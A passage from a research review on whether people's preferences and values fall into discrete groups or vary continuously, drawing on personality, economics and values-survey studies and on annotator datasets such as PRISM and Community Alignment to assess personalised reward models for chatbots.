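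Psychologists disagree about how many clusters to expect. *Personality types revisited* lists earlier studies of more than 1,000 people in which researchers settled on three, four or five clusters, including one in which they preferred three for a German sample and four for an Australian one. Two of the four types in the 2018 study had profiles that earlier researchers had not found.

Freudenstein and colleagues reanalysed one of the four datasets in 2019 and found that only 42% of respondents belonged to exactly one of the four types. They argued that a model of personality should cover everyone. In *Reply to: Four personality types may be neither robust nor exhaustive*, Gerlach, Revelle and Amaral (2019) accepted the 42% figure but rejected this requirement. They wrote that they had aimed only to find regions with more people than expected, not to assign everyone to a type. Around the centre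 of the reserved type, for example, they counted up to 75% more people than in randomised data. They also suggested a stricter rule for membership, under which only 5% of respondents belong to any type.

Types in this sense can leave people out, whereas a latent class model places everyone in a group. If a developer built one reward model for each of four types and only 5% of annotators belonged to any type, the other 95% would still need a model.

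A second criticism was that the dense regions might not be evidence of clusters at all. Katahira, Kunisato and colleagues (2020), in *Commentary: A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types*, simulated a population with two traits and a single, lopsided peak, then applied the 2018 method. The best fit used seven bell curves to imitate the lopsided shape. Three of them passed the test for "meaningful" clusters, although the population had none. About 45% of the simulated people fell into one of these three, close to Freudenstein's 42%. The simulation showed that the original types could be artefacts, but it did not establish that they were, because the researchers did not measure how much this problem had affected the original results.

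Gerlach, Revelle and Amaral, in *Reply to Katahira et al.*, conceded that skewness can create false clusters. They added that even with 145,388 simulated people, the skewed population was barely distinguishable from the seven-curve mixture fitted to it. But they argued that skewness could not explain their own data. Scoring above or below average on each of five traits gives 32 combinations. Three of the four types correspond to one of these combinations each, and all three combinations were among the five whose counts most exceeded those expected from skewness alone.

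This reply does not fully answer the criticism, because Gerlach and colleagues calculated the expected numbers by assuming that the five traits were unrelated. Katahira and colleagues had said that skewness produces false clusters only when the traits are also related, so the reply does not rule out their explanation. Relationships between traits can make some combinations common without any groups. For example, if two traits follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.3, about 30% of people will score above average on both, compared with 25% if the traits are unrelated.

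Both sides agree that personality has no well-separated groups, but they disagree about how pronounced the clusters are. Gerlach told Live Science, in *Are These Four Personality Types for Real?*, that "people are located all over" and compared the clusters to lumps in pancake batter. Two other psychologists, Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee, said in the same article that even real clusters would describe people poorly. One person in the "role model" cluster might be extremely organised but only slightly kinder than average, while another might be the reverse. A developer who trained on four clusters of annotators would similarly lose the differences between annotators within each cluster.

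### Types of generosity

The strongest evidence for types comes from experiments on how people divide money. In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018) gave university students in Zurich 117 choices between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. Of the 200 students who took part in February 2010, 174 returned three months later and faced the same choices again. The researchers excluded 14 of them for choosing very inconsistently, leaving 160.

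The model resembles the Bradley–Terry model, with a payoff calculation in place of a learned reward. A division of money has the utility

U = (1 − w) × (own payoff) + w × (the other person's payoff),

and the probability of choosing division X over division Y is σ(s(U(X) − U(Y))). Here w is the weight a person gives to the other's payoff and s is how consistently they follow their preferences. The weight can change depending on whether the person is richer or poorer than the other and whether the other has just treated them kindly or unkindly. In one pair, a student could take 1,050 points and leave the other person 270, or take 690 and leave 390. The second option costs 360 points and gives the other person 120, so only someone with a weight above 0.75 would usually choose it.

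Bruhin and colleagues fitted a latent class model and found three types.

| Type | Share of students | When richer than the other person | When poorer than the other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | About 40% | Pays up to 86 cents to give the other $1 | Pays up to 19 cents to give the other $1 |
| Moderately altruistic | About 50% | Pays up to 15 cents to give the other $1 | Pays up to 7 cents to give the other $1 |
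| Averse to being behind | About 10% | No significant willingness to give | Pays up to 78 cents to take $1 from the other |

These types differ in more than degree, since the third group will pay to hurt someone who is better off, while the other two will pay to help. A single average preference would hide this minority, because the model estimated mild altruism for the average student and treated every choice to reduce the other person's payoff as a random mistake.

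The model assigned almost every student to one type with a probability close to 1. This does not show that the types are discrete, because 117 choices can produce near-certain assignments even if people vary smoothly, as in the earlier example of an annotator who belonged to neither of two groups. Bruhin and colleagues chose three types over two or four partly because three gave the clearest assignments relative to the model's fit. That criterion cannot be calculated for a single group, so it could not have shown that there were no types.

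The types were fairly stable. After three months, 76% of students were in the same type as before, compared with about 42% if they had been assigned at random in the same proportions. The models with two and four types changed significantly between sessions, which further supports using three. But a stable continuum can also produce stable assignments. If a researcher cut a single bell curve into slices of 10%, 50% and 40%, and people's positions had a correlation of 0.85 between sessions, about 75% would land in the same slice twice. The smallest type was the least stable, as only 56.5% of its members in the second session had belonged to it in the first.

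A better test is whether the types predict behaviour in new situations. In the second session, the students also played trust games, in which they decided whether to repay another player's trust at some cost to themselves. Demographic and personality measures explained 5.9% of the variation in whether they repaid it. Adding predictions from the three types raised this to 34.9%, and adding each student's individual estimates raised it only to 37.4%. The three types therefore predicted behaviour almost as well as 160 separate sets of preferences. Yet the last improvement was statistically significant, so students of the same type differed in ways that carried over to a new game. The types also implied that students who were averse to being behind would never repay trust, but many did when the cost was low or moderate.

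The researchers fitted models with one preference for everyone, a few types, and a separate preference for each student, but they did not fit a continuous distribution of preferences. The separate estimates are a weak comparison for the few-types model because they are very noisy, and partial pooling would reduce that noise. The experiment shows that three types can summarise these students' generosity well, but not that they do so better than a continuous distribution would.

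Other experiments suggest that the types researchers find depend on the choices they offer participants. Bruhin and colleagues found no purely selfish type, while earlier studies that defined their types in advance had classified 44–54% of people as purely selfish. Bruhin's team suspects that those experiments could not distinguish selfish people from people who help only when it costs them little. The same student could therefore count as selfish in one experiment and moderately altruistic in another. The types also depend on who takes part. In a German internet panel of 3,500 people, about two-thirds disliked inequality whether they were ahead or behind, a combination that did not appear as a type among the Zurich students.

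### Consumer choice

Marketing researchers have compared discrete and continuous models directly. Andrews, Ansari and Currim (2002) did so for conjoint analysis, in which people rate descriptions of products with different features. The continuous models fitted the data better, but the two kinds of model were equally good at recovering people's tastes and predicting held-out ratings. *An Empirical Comparison of Logit Choice Models with Discrete versus Continuous Representations of Heterogeneity* (Andrews, Ainslie and Currim, 2002) compared them on choices, which are closer to preference labels than ratings are.

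When models with discrete groups and models with continuous variation predict equally well, a developer who only wants accurate predictions can use either. A reward model's accuracy on new labels from the same annotators may then be weak evidence about whether those annotators form groups.

### From personality and money to chatbot answers

Researchers have rarely tested whether moral and political attitudes form groups. Among the 279 taxometric articles that Haslam and colleagues collected, the closest examples concern racist attitudes and religious fundamentalism. Denson, Iyer and Lickel found in 2010 that explicit prejudice is a matter of degree. Religious fundamentalism appeared categorical in samples of young people from Egypt and Saudi Arabia, but both results come from one article and no other team has replicated them. The mixture models of Irish voters and of Europeans' policy rankings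 described earlier don't test whether groups exist, because they assume a set of types from the start.

The result on fundamentalism is weak evidence, but it fits a pattern that Haslam and colleagues note in their candidate categories. Most involve specific behaviours, preferences or beliefs, such as gambling or fundamentalist religion, rather than broad traits. They speculate that strong motives may draw people towards one state or another, as mutually reinforcing opinions can in the network models discussed earlier. If so, annotators would be more likely to form discrete groups over religion than over style.

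The psychological evidence is a reasonable guide to preferences about style, because a liking for short or formal answers seems closer to a personality trait than to a belief system. But we can't treat the five-to-one ratio as a probability that any given preference varies continuously, because psychologists chose which traits to study, many of the results concern mental disorders, and several studies often examined the same trait. Most taxometric studies also test one trait at a time, so they could miss groups that share an unusual combination of ordinary preferences.

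The money experiments are closer to annotation in format, since people made many choices between two options and researchers could follow them over time. But the motives are quite different, because the students were giving up their own money, while annotators usually judge answers for unknown users, under a company's instructions, and lose nothing by choosing one answer over another. Those instructions may push annotators towards a shared standard, which would make any groups harder to see.

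Annotators' labels are also noisier than most psychological tests. Gerlach and colleagues calculate that, on a test with a reliability of 0.8, someone who scores exactly average on a trait can be statistically distinguished from only 40% of other respondents. Personality questionnaires are at most that reliable, and they ask many questions about each trait. Annotators in the memory study often switched their preference when they repeated a single comparison. If annotators' types were as close together as the four personality clusters, a developer with a few labels per person would assign many people to the wrong type.

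## Evidence from values surveys within and between countries

Annotators seem most likely to fall into groups on questions about religion and morality, and values surveys cover both topics in dozens of countries. Researchers can use the answers to measure how well nationality predicts a person's values. Nationality is also one of the easiest things for a developer to record about an annotator.

### Countries on a map

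The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarised answers to the World Values Survey with two dimensions. The first runs from traditional values, which stress religion, authority, family ties and national pride, to secular-rational values, which give more weight to reason and individual choice. The second runs from survival values to self-expression values. People at the survival end prioritise economic and physical security and tend to be less trusting and tolerant, while people at the self-expression end care more about the environment, equality and having a say in decisions.

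Inglehart and Welzel found these dimensions by factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden dimensions that account for the correlations among many answers. The questions covered the importance of God in the respondent's life, national pride, and whether abortion and homosexuality are justifiable, according to Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment study.

Researchers place a country on the map by averaging its respondents' scores on each dimension. They then draw zones around countries with similar averages. Because the zones are based on averages, they don't show how much people within each country vary.

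Inglehart and Welzel argued in 2010 that variation within countries hardly matters, because differences between countries "dwarf the differences within given societies". Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt reply in the working paper *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe* that this is not true of Europe. Earlier work by Magun and Rudnev, using a different set of values questions, found that the averages of European countries were much less than two within-country standard deviations apart. Even if two countries' averages were that far apart, 16% of people would be closer to the other country's average than to their own.

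### How much variation lies between countries

The largest recent comparison is *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (2025), which covers 147,260 people in 88 countries. For each survey question, the researchers calculated the intraclass correlation:

ICC = V_between / (V_between + V_within),

where V_between is the variance of the country averages and V_within is the variance among people in the same country. An ICC of 26% means that 26% of the variation in answers lies between countries.

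The table's first column of figures gives the average ICC for six domains. These averages come from a narrower dataset of 87,882 people in 59 countries, which the researchers preferred because a smaller proportion of its countries are Western. The other two columns translate each ICC into a comparison between a country one standard deviation above the average country and a country one standard deviation below it, assuming that answers within both countries follow bell curves of equal width.

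| Domain | Variation between countries | Separation of the two countries | Chance that a random person from the higher country scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 9% | 0.6 | 67% |
| Economy | 13% | 0.8 | 71% |
| Corruption | 17% | 0.9 | 74% |
| Migration | 17% | 0.9 | 74% |
| Religion | 26% | 1.2 | 80% |
| Sexuality | 31% | 1.3 | 83% |

A sample drawn equally from the two countries would have a single peak in every domain, because their separation is below 2. More extreme countries could produce two peaks. If one country were two standard deviations above the average country and the other two below, their separation on religion would be 2.4. The 88-country study also grouped people by town, region and cultural zone, and the pattern across domains was similar.

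These figures probably understate the role of countries, because answers to single questions contain random error, which counts as variation within countries. If half the within-country variation on religion is such error, averaging ten questions would raise the share between countries from 26% to about 39%. That is a substantial share, but most of the variation would still be within countries.

The psychologists Michael Minkov and Geert Hofstede defended the idea of national cultures in 2012. According to Magun and colleagues, they grouped regions by their average values and found that regions of the same country often fell into the same cluster. This is evidence that national borders matter, but averaging removes most of the variation between individuals. If two countries' averages were only 0.5 standard deviations apart, 40% of people would be closer to the other country's average. The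 average of 200 people from one region would have a standard error of only about 0.07 standard deviations, so the regions of the two countries would still form two tight, well-separated clusters.

Individuals can also cluster by country when researchers combine enough questions. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2023), in *Endogenous Partitions*, pooled answers from the United States, China and Zimbabwe and used an algorithm to divide the respondents into three clusters without using their country. One cluster contained 96.5% of the Chinese respondents, another 98.2% of the Zimbabweans and the third 79.5% of the Americans. Most of the remaining Americans fell into the mainly Zimbabwean cluster.

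This result is compatible with heavy overlap on each question, because small differences add up. If two countries are 0.6 standard deviations apart on each of 40 unrelated questions, they are 0.6 × √40, or about 3.8, standard deviations apart on all 40 together. A company that recruited annotators from three distant countries might therefore find discrete groups. But Desmet and colleagues chose countries on three different continents, and adding countries with intermediate values could fill the gaps. The same method separated East and West Germans much less clearly, especially in 2018, when East Germans made up 20% of one cluster and 10% of the other.

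### Value classes in Europe

In *Within- and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt (2016) classified people by their values instead of their nationality. They applied latent class analysis to European Social Survey data from 29 countries. The survey includes a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in which respondents read 21 short descriptions of people with different priorities and rate how much each person resembles them. The answers yield two dimensions. One contrasts openness to change with conservation, which covers security, conformity and tradition. The other contrasts self-transcendence, or concern for others, with self-enhancement, which covers success and power.

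The analysis produced five classes, and most countries were likely to have members of all five. Countries differed mainly in the proportion of people in each class. People in Nordic and Western European countries were more likely than people elsewhere in Europe to belong to the class with the strongest preferences for openness and self-transcendence.

The team's earlier working paper reports a similar analysis in more detail. It covered 61,299 people in 33 countries and found six classes, all present in every country.

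| Share of Europeans | Openness or conservation | Self-transcendence or self-enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | Little preference | Little preference |
| 23% | Moderate preference for conservation | Moderate preference for self-transcendence |
| 15% | Weak preference for conservation | Strongest preference for self-transcendence |
| 10% | Moderate preference for openness | Strong preference for self-transcendence |
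| 9% | Strongest preference for conservation | Strong preference for self-transcendence |
| 5% | Moderate preference for openness | Weak preference for self-enhancement |

The class in the third row made up 36% of people in France but only 4% in Russia. A developer who used nationality as a proxy for values would often be wrong, since 64% of French people belong to other classes.

The classes may be parts of a continuum. The largest consists of people without strong preferences, as we would expect if people formed a single continuous distribution with most of them near the middle. Many of the other classes differ in how strongly they hold a preference rather than in its direction. The number of classes is also unsettled. Magun and Rudnev used four clusters in earlier work with k-means, and the team later found six classes and then five with different samples of countries.

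The strongest evidence for the five classes is their stability over time. *The Stability of the Value Typology of Europeans* (Rudnev, Magun and Schmidt, 2014) tested this with surveys from 2008, 2010 and 2012, covering 155,467 respondents in total. Five classes with similar profiles appeared in all three rounds, although the researchers could treat only some of the response probabilities as equal across rounds. The share of each country's respondents in each class was also stable. Rudnev and colleagues conclude that the classification "reflects the natural structure of European societies".

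This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Each round surveyed different people, so the stability check can't show that anyone stayed in the same class. A stable continuum could also produce the same classes each time, as with the Zurich students' types. To rule this out, the team would have to compare the classes with a continuous model, but the check only compared class models across years. The team chose latent classes because they were "interested in clusters, not factors", as they wrote in the working paper.

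### Dividing a society into two

Desmet and colleagues looked for groups within each of 81 countries, using about 200 World Values Survey questions. For each country, they reduced the answers to a few principal components, the dimensions that capture the most variation, and used k-means to divide people into clusters. They measured success by how much the clusters reduced the average squared distance between members of the same group.

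Dividing people into two clusters on the first component reduced this distance by 68.5% on average. To judge whether this is strong evidence of a divided society, we can compare it with the reduction the same method would produce in populations with known distributions.

| Distribution of people on the first component | Reduction from two clusters |
|---|---|
| Single bell curve | 64% |
| Two equal groups, separation 2 | 68% |
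| Two equal groups, separation 3 | 75% |
| Flat, with no groups | 75% |
| Two equal groups, separation 4 | 81% |

We would expect the average result from either two groups so close together that their peaks merge or a single continuum somewhat flatter than a bell curve. With two components, the average reduction fell to 41.5%. A bell-shaped distribution would give the same result if the first component had nearly twice the variance of the second.

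Dividing people by gender reduced the distance by only 1.3%, and dividing them by education reduced it by 3%. This is good evidence that demographic groups are poor substitutes for groups based on values. It doesn't show that the value-based groups are distinct, because k-means would reduce the distance more than gender does even in a population without distinct groups.

Some countries may be more divided than the average suggests. In South Korea, dividing respondents into two clusters on two components reduced the distance by 51.4%. A bell-shaped distribution could match this only if the first component had more than four times the variance of the second. The Korean clusters differed sharply on the importance of religion, belief in heaven and attendance at services, but were very similar on the other questions compared. Religion and morality also largely defined the clusters in the United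 States, while confidence in government and other institutions mattered more in Nigeria.

These results fit the idea that annotators are more likely to form groups over religion than over style. However, some of the survey's questions allow only two answers, and answers to the questions about heaven and hell are highly correlated. On a scale that combines several such questions, people's scores can cluster near the ends even if the strength of their belief varies smoothly.

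In the United States, party now predicts people's values better than it used to. In *Latent Polarization*, Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2025) found that the distance between value-based clusters had been high but fairly stable for forty years, while voters for the two main parties had moved apart in their values and come to resemble the clusters more closely. In 2023, the same researchers had reported a recent increase in the distance between clusters. A developer who grouped American annotators by party could therefore see a widening gap even if the overall distribution of values had hardly changed.

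### The Community Alignment survey

The values that surveys measure with questions about God and abortion may not affect which wedding toasts or productivity tips people prefer from a chatbot. To find out whether they do, Zhang and colleagues first ran an exploratory study with about 200 people in each of five countries. Participants chose among responses that differed in values and described their own ideal answers. The two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions distinguished people's preferences better than individualism or views on gender roles did, so the researchers prioritized them in the main survey.

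The main survey used 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom" and "Who were the Normans?" Each came with four short responses from the language model Llama 3.3 70B. One was the model's default answer, and the other three were hand-picked to cover both ends of a value dimension and a balanced position between them. Each of YouGov's 15,000 participants, 3,000 from each country, chose a favourite response to each of 20 randomly selected prompts.

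The researchers scored a secular-rational choice as 1, a balanced choice as 0.5 and a traditional choice as 0, then averaged each person's scores. They did the same for self-expression and survival. The scores had a single peak near the middle, with many people in each quadrant.

The five countries had very similar distributions, even though Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions are known for separating countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the prompts were everyday and non-political. If so, the distributions may not have a single peak for prompts about religion or abortion, where people could differ more.

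The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 language models from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more secular or more traditional than the balanced response, and whether it was closer to self-expression or survival values. Nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values in English, but some moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. To measure how many people the models represented, the researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both.

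### How much the single peak can show

The single peak is weaker evidence than a sample of 15,000 suggests, because each person's score is based on very few choices. About 14 of the 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, seven for each. The researchers also excluded every choice of Llama's default answer, which people chose from 35% of the time in India to 61% in the United States. That leaves about three choices per dimension for a typical American and four or five for a typical Indian.

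Suppose a population has two equal groups, one traditional and one secular, whose members choose their own side's response more often than the other side's. The table shows the separation between the groups' scores for different numbers of choices per person. The distribution of scores has two peaks only when the separation is above about 2.

| Own side / balanced / other side | 3 choices | 5 choices | 20 choices |
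|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 2.6 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 50% / 35% / 15% | 1.7 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| 45% / 35% / 20% | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.9 |

The survey is therefore some evidence against two large groups with strongly opposed tastes, since such groups would probably have produced visible peaks. But groups like those in the second row would produce one peak among Americans and barely two among Indians. With 20 choices per person, even the groups in the last row would be easy to see.

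Leaving out the default answers could also have obscured groups. The exclusion was justified because the default was usually a second secular or self-expression option, so counting it would have skewed the scores. But people with secular tastes may have chosen the default often, and removing those choices would pull their scores towards the middle.

Random error could also make people seem more varied than they are. If nobody had a lasting preference and everyone picked at random among the traditional, balanced and secular responses, with three choices per dimension, about 14% of people would fall in each quadrant. The rest would score exactly 0.5 on at least one dimension. Finding people in every quadrant is therefore not enough to show that they hold different values.

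The 41% figure has the same weakness. If the lowest model scores were exactly at the balanced point, about 40% of these random choosers would count as represented. The finding that the models lack variety doesn't depend on this calculation, but the survey gives a poor estimate of how many people have lasting preferences that the models don't meet.

As a simple check, researchers could split each person's choices into two halves by prompt and compare the scores. If one half did not predict the other, the spread between people would be mostly noise. Otherwise, researchers could estimate how much of the spread was real and whether the distribution still had one peak after removing the noise.

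### When candidate responses are too alike

Annotators can also seem to share preferences because they never see the responses they would disagree about. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, but a model may offer only secular answers.

Strong disagreement between annotators can be hard to notice in their choices when the responses differ only a little. Suppose half of annotators have a weight of +3 on religious content and half have −3. If one response is a full unit more religious than the other, the first group chooses it 95% of the time and the second 5%. With the same weights but a difference of only 0.1, the rates are 57% and 43%, and each annotator would have to label about 45 such pairs before the annotators' choice rates formed two peaks.

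Zhang and colleagues tested whether this problem affects training, using prompts from PRISM. They had GPT-4o choose the response that best expressed a given value, so the labels reflected one fixed criterion rather than people's mixed or changing tastes. They trained models on these choices and measured how often a trained model's answer expressed the value more than the original model's answer did.

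Training Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimisation to favour traditional values had no effect when the candidate responses were four ordinary samples from one model, and the trained model won 49% of comparisons. It won 56% when the candidates were PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models. It won 81% when a single model was asked to write four responses representing diverse values, a technique the researchers call negatively correlated sampling. On the prompts from the human survey, this technique raised the share of response sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%.

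The researchers used this technique to build the Community Alignment dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. They asked annotators to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might want, which should make lasting differences easier to see than instructions to apply a shared standard would. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, and at least ten people labelled the responses to each of 2,582 prompts.

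The dataset records who made each choice, so researchers can use it to fit reward models for individuals or groups. It is less suited to counting peaks in the distribution of views on a particular value. The instruction to write diverse responses did not specify which values should differ, so 67 comparisons may include only a few about religion. The annotators are also less representative than the YouGov sample, partly because they all had to know some English.

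## Evidence from annotators' own labels

Values surveys can only suggest how annotators might differ, so researchers have to study the labels themselves to find out. Few datasets record who gave each label, and many tests of personalised reward models use invented users instead. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, relies on three popular benchmarks. Two of them construct users who favour different qualities in a response, and the third simulates each user by combining existing reward models. As with the planted groups described earlier, a method that succeeds on these benchmarks has found differences that the benchmarks' designers built in.

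PRISM and Community Alignment are the main sources of real labels. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that PRISM's participants wrote down in 2023 how they wanted an AI model to behave, then held conversations with language models. They rated up to four responses to each opening prompt and continued with the model they had rated highest. In total they gave 68,371 ratings, or about 46 per person. Participants wrote their own prompts, so few of them judged the same responses. The researchers also told the models to keep answers under 50 words, so participants who disagreed about length had little chance to show it.

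### Groups based on written values

The strongest evidence that annotators fall into a few groups comes from *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), which used six datasets. Only one of them contains preferences between chatbot responses.

| Dataset | Subject of the ratings | Raters | Average ratings per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Survey questions on US opinion | 10,000 people | 73 |
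| DICES | Toxicity in conversations with chatbots | 160 people | 406 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Hate speech | 864 people | 43 |
| ValuePrism | Moral judgements | 4,500 values | 44 |
| Habermas-Likert | Survey questions on UK opinion | 259 people | 12 |
| PRISM | Chatbot responses | 1,400 people | 6 |

For each rater, the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro received some of their ratings and wrote a value profile, a short description of values that might explain them. The researchers then trained a smaller model to predict the rater's other ratings from this profile. They measured how much the profile helped as

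usable information = average loss without the profile − average loss with it,

where the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual rating. If a profile raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.7, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.357, so the profile is worth 0.336 units of information. On the four larger datasets, the profiles kept more than 70% of the usable information in the ratings they summarised.

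To form groups, the researchers searched 100 of these profiles for the two, four or eight that best predicted everyone's ratings when each rater was assigned one of them. Unlike most clustering methods, this works even when no two people have rated the same item.

Two clusters of raters kept 60% of the usable information on DICES and 51% on OpinionQA, and eight clusters predicted ratings about as well as a separate profile for each person. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that most raters in these datasets may fall into "one of very few 'modes' of agreement".

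A population without groups could produce much the same results. Suppose people's sensitivity to toxicity follows a bell curve on the log-odds scale, with a standard deviation of 1, and a typical person calls a certain comment toxic half the time. Knowing everyone's exact sensitivity would reduce the average loss by about 0.093. Knowing only which half of the curve each person is in would reduce it by about 0.063, or 67% as much. Knowing which of eight slices each person is in would give nearly the full reduction.

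The 67% is a best case, since the researchers had to choose the real clusters from 100 candidate profiles and had limited ratings for assigning people to them. Still, we can't treat 60% as evidence of discrete groups when a continuous distribution could produce a higher figure.

The descriptions of the DICES clusters also suggest a single scale. One profile includes a "high tolerance for offensive language" and the other a "strong reaction to overt negativity", and the researchers interpret the difference as overall sensitivity to toxicity. With four clusters, some profiles include more specific ideas, such as that context and intent matter, so people may differ in more than sensitivity. Sorensen and colleagues did not test a model that gives each person a single sensitivity score, so their study doesn't show whether groups describe these people better than a continuum does.

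Clusters kept less of the information on hate speech and moral judgements, though still at least 20%. Sorensen and colleagues say that either their method failed to find the best groups or the differences are harder to categorise. Even if there are no groups, clusters could keep less information on these topics because people differ along more dimensions. If people vary smoothly and equally along three unrelated dimensions, the best division into two clusters captures only about 21% of the variance, a third of what it captures when they vary along one.

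The result for moral judgements comes from ValuePrism, where each "rater" is a value, right or duty rather than a person, and the rating records whether an action is moral from that point of view. Thousands of different values may well not fall into groups even if the people who hold them do.

The study gives firmer evidence about demographic groups. On each dataset, value clusters predicted ratings better than the best single demographic variable. Two clusters beat country on DICES, and four beat political ideology on OpinionQA and religiosity on hate speech. The OpinionQA clusters were still strongly linked to politics, as one was almost entirely conservative and another mostly liberal. On DICES, each cluster drew about equally from every demographic group, so a developer who sorted these raters by demographics would miss most of the differences in how they judge toxicity.

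PRISM, the dataset closest to preference labels, produced the least certain results. The researchers used only the first turn of each conversation, which left about six comparisons per person, and accuracy varied widely between training runs. In one profile, the person "appreciates simplicity", while in another they appreciate "nuanced and comprehensive answers". This difference in taste is plausible, but with so few comparisons it would be hard to tell whether it reflects two types of people, two points on a single scale, or chance.

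### Groups based on agreement

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) grouped annotators more directly. They used 40 datasets in 18 languages, in which annotators had labelled texts for sentiment, emotion or hate speech. For each pair of annotators, they calculated how often the two agreed on the texts both had labelled, adjusting for chance where possible. They then used k-means to cluster annotators who agreed with each other, and trained models on the clusters' labels.

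Clustering applied to only 15 of the datasets. In the others, the same few people had labelled every text, so each person counted as a cluster. On 11 of the 15, a vote among cluster models predicted the correct label better than a vote among models of individual annotators. The difference was especially large for sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin, where the vote among cluster models scored 51.4 out of 100, compared with 24.0 for the vote among individual models.

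These results are stronger evidence that pooling annotators helps than that annotators form discrete groups. In the Nigerian Pidgin data, one of the 11 annotators contributed 46% of the labels and another only 4%, so some models trained on individual annotators had very little data. Pooling gives such models more data even if the group boundaries are arbitrary. The researchers did not compare their clusters with random ones or with a model in which annotators varied continuously.

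They also chose the number of clusters in advance, based on the smallest number of annotators per text. They used three clusters in nearly every case and five in one, and they recommend odd numbers to avoid ties when the clusters vote. The "correct" label was the majority's choice, so a model could score well without representing the minority at all. The study is useful for improving predictions of majority labels, but it gives almost no evidence about whether disagreement forms discrete groups or varies continuously.

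### A direct test of personal differences

Annotators' labels can support either groups or a continuum only if a model predicts choices better when it is given each annotator's identity. Eldagla and colleagues tested this with Reward Basis Decomposition, their low-rank reward model, which adds a personal deviation for each annotator to a set of shared weights. After fitting the model, they set every deviation to zero and measured how much accuracy changed.

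The Community Alignment analysis used 200 English-language annotators with at least 50 usable pairs of responses each. The median annotator had 225 pairs, probably from about 75 choices, since a choice among four responses gives three pairs. The model predicted about 67% of held-out pairs, compared with 64% for the pretrained reward model it was built on. Removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, so the whole improvement came from the shared weights.

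On PRISM, a person's own weights predicted their choices no better than the weights of another person picked at random.

The researchers ruled out some simple explanations. Their method penalises large deviations, which might have hidden real differences, but removing the penalty made no difference. Restricting the Community Alignment test to the 37 people with at least 250 pairs made no difference either. The researchers also estimated personal weights for 60 new users from a few labels each, but using those weights made predictions slightly worse.

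| Pairs from the new user | Accuracy with shared weights only | Accuracy with personal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

A method might find no differences because it can't detect them, so the researchers tested theirs on simulated annotators whose tastes did differ. They first simulated 60 annotators who all judged the same pool of responses. Shared weights predicted 52% of the annotators' choices, barely better than guessing, while each annotator's own weights predicted 91%.

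They then planted two groups with opposed preferences in PRISM itself. They took the embeddings of real response pairs (the lists of 4,096 numbers the reward model uses to represent text), removed any existing preference along one direction, and replaced it with a strong preference that pointed one way for one group and the opposite way for the other. With 15 pairs per person, accuracy rose from 54% without the planted preference to 83% with it. If PRISM's participants had formed two groups as strongly opposed as these along a single direction, the method would have found them.

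The planted preference was very strong, however, at half the typical distance between the embeddings of two responses. If the difference between two responses were spread evenly over all 4,096 directions, only about 1/64 of that distance would lie along any one of them, so the planted preference would be about 32 times the usual difference along one direction. Real embeddings aren't so even, but the test clearly doesn't rule out groups with weaker preferences. The researchers acknowledge this, and that they can't exclude preferences that the embeddings encode in a different way. They also used only one pretrained reward model, built on Llama 3.1 8B.

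### The retest of LoRe

The same study found a formatting fault in the released code for LoRe, the low-rank method of Bose and colleagues. The code stored each chosen response as ordinary text but each rejected response as a list, which put brackets and quotation marks around it. A model could therefore identify the chosen response by its punctuation, in both the training and test data. Once Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. Correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicated that this fault explained the gap between the published results and the new ones.

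On the corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe correctly predicted 99.5% of its training pairs but only 61% of held-out pairs, below the pretrained model's 64%. It had mostly memorised individual choices. People's preferences may still be blends of a few shared rewards, but LoRe's published accuracy is no longer evidence for this.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *One Adapts to Any* that their method consistently beats other personalised reward models. It also builds each user's reward from shared functions, but it trains the starting weights so that a few labels are enough to adapt them to a new user. During training, users whose choices are hard to predict get extra influence. Part of the gain could come from better starting weights, which every user shares, just as Reward Basis Decomposition beat LoRe without any help from its personal terms. Setting the personal adjustments to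 zero would show how much they contribute.

### What returning users preferred

Kirk and colleagues tested personalisation on the people it was meant for. In 2025, two years after the original study, they brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- an unmodified version of Llama 3.1 8B
- the same model fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM labels
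- a version fine-tuned on the same labels but with a learned code for each participant, built as a weighted combination of shared components
- a Llama model whose prompt described the participant.

Participants wrote an opening prompt, chose their favourite of the four responses and continued talking to all four models. They then ranked the models and rated them from 0 to 100.

| Model | Share of first choices | Average rating compared with the unmodified model |
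|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with personal codes | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled labels | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – |
| Prompted with a personal description | 17.7% | −3.6 |

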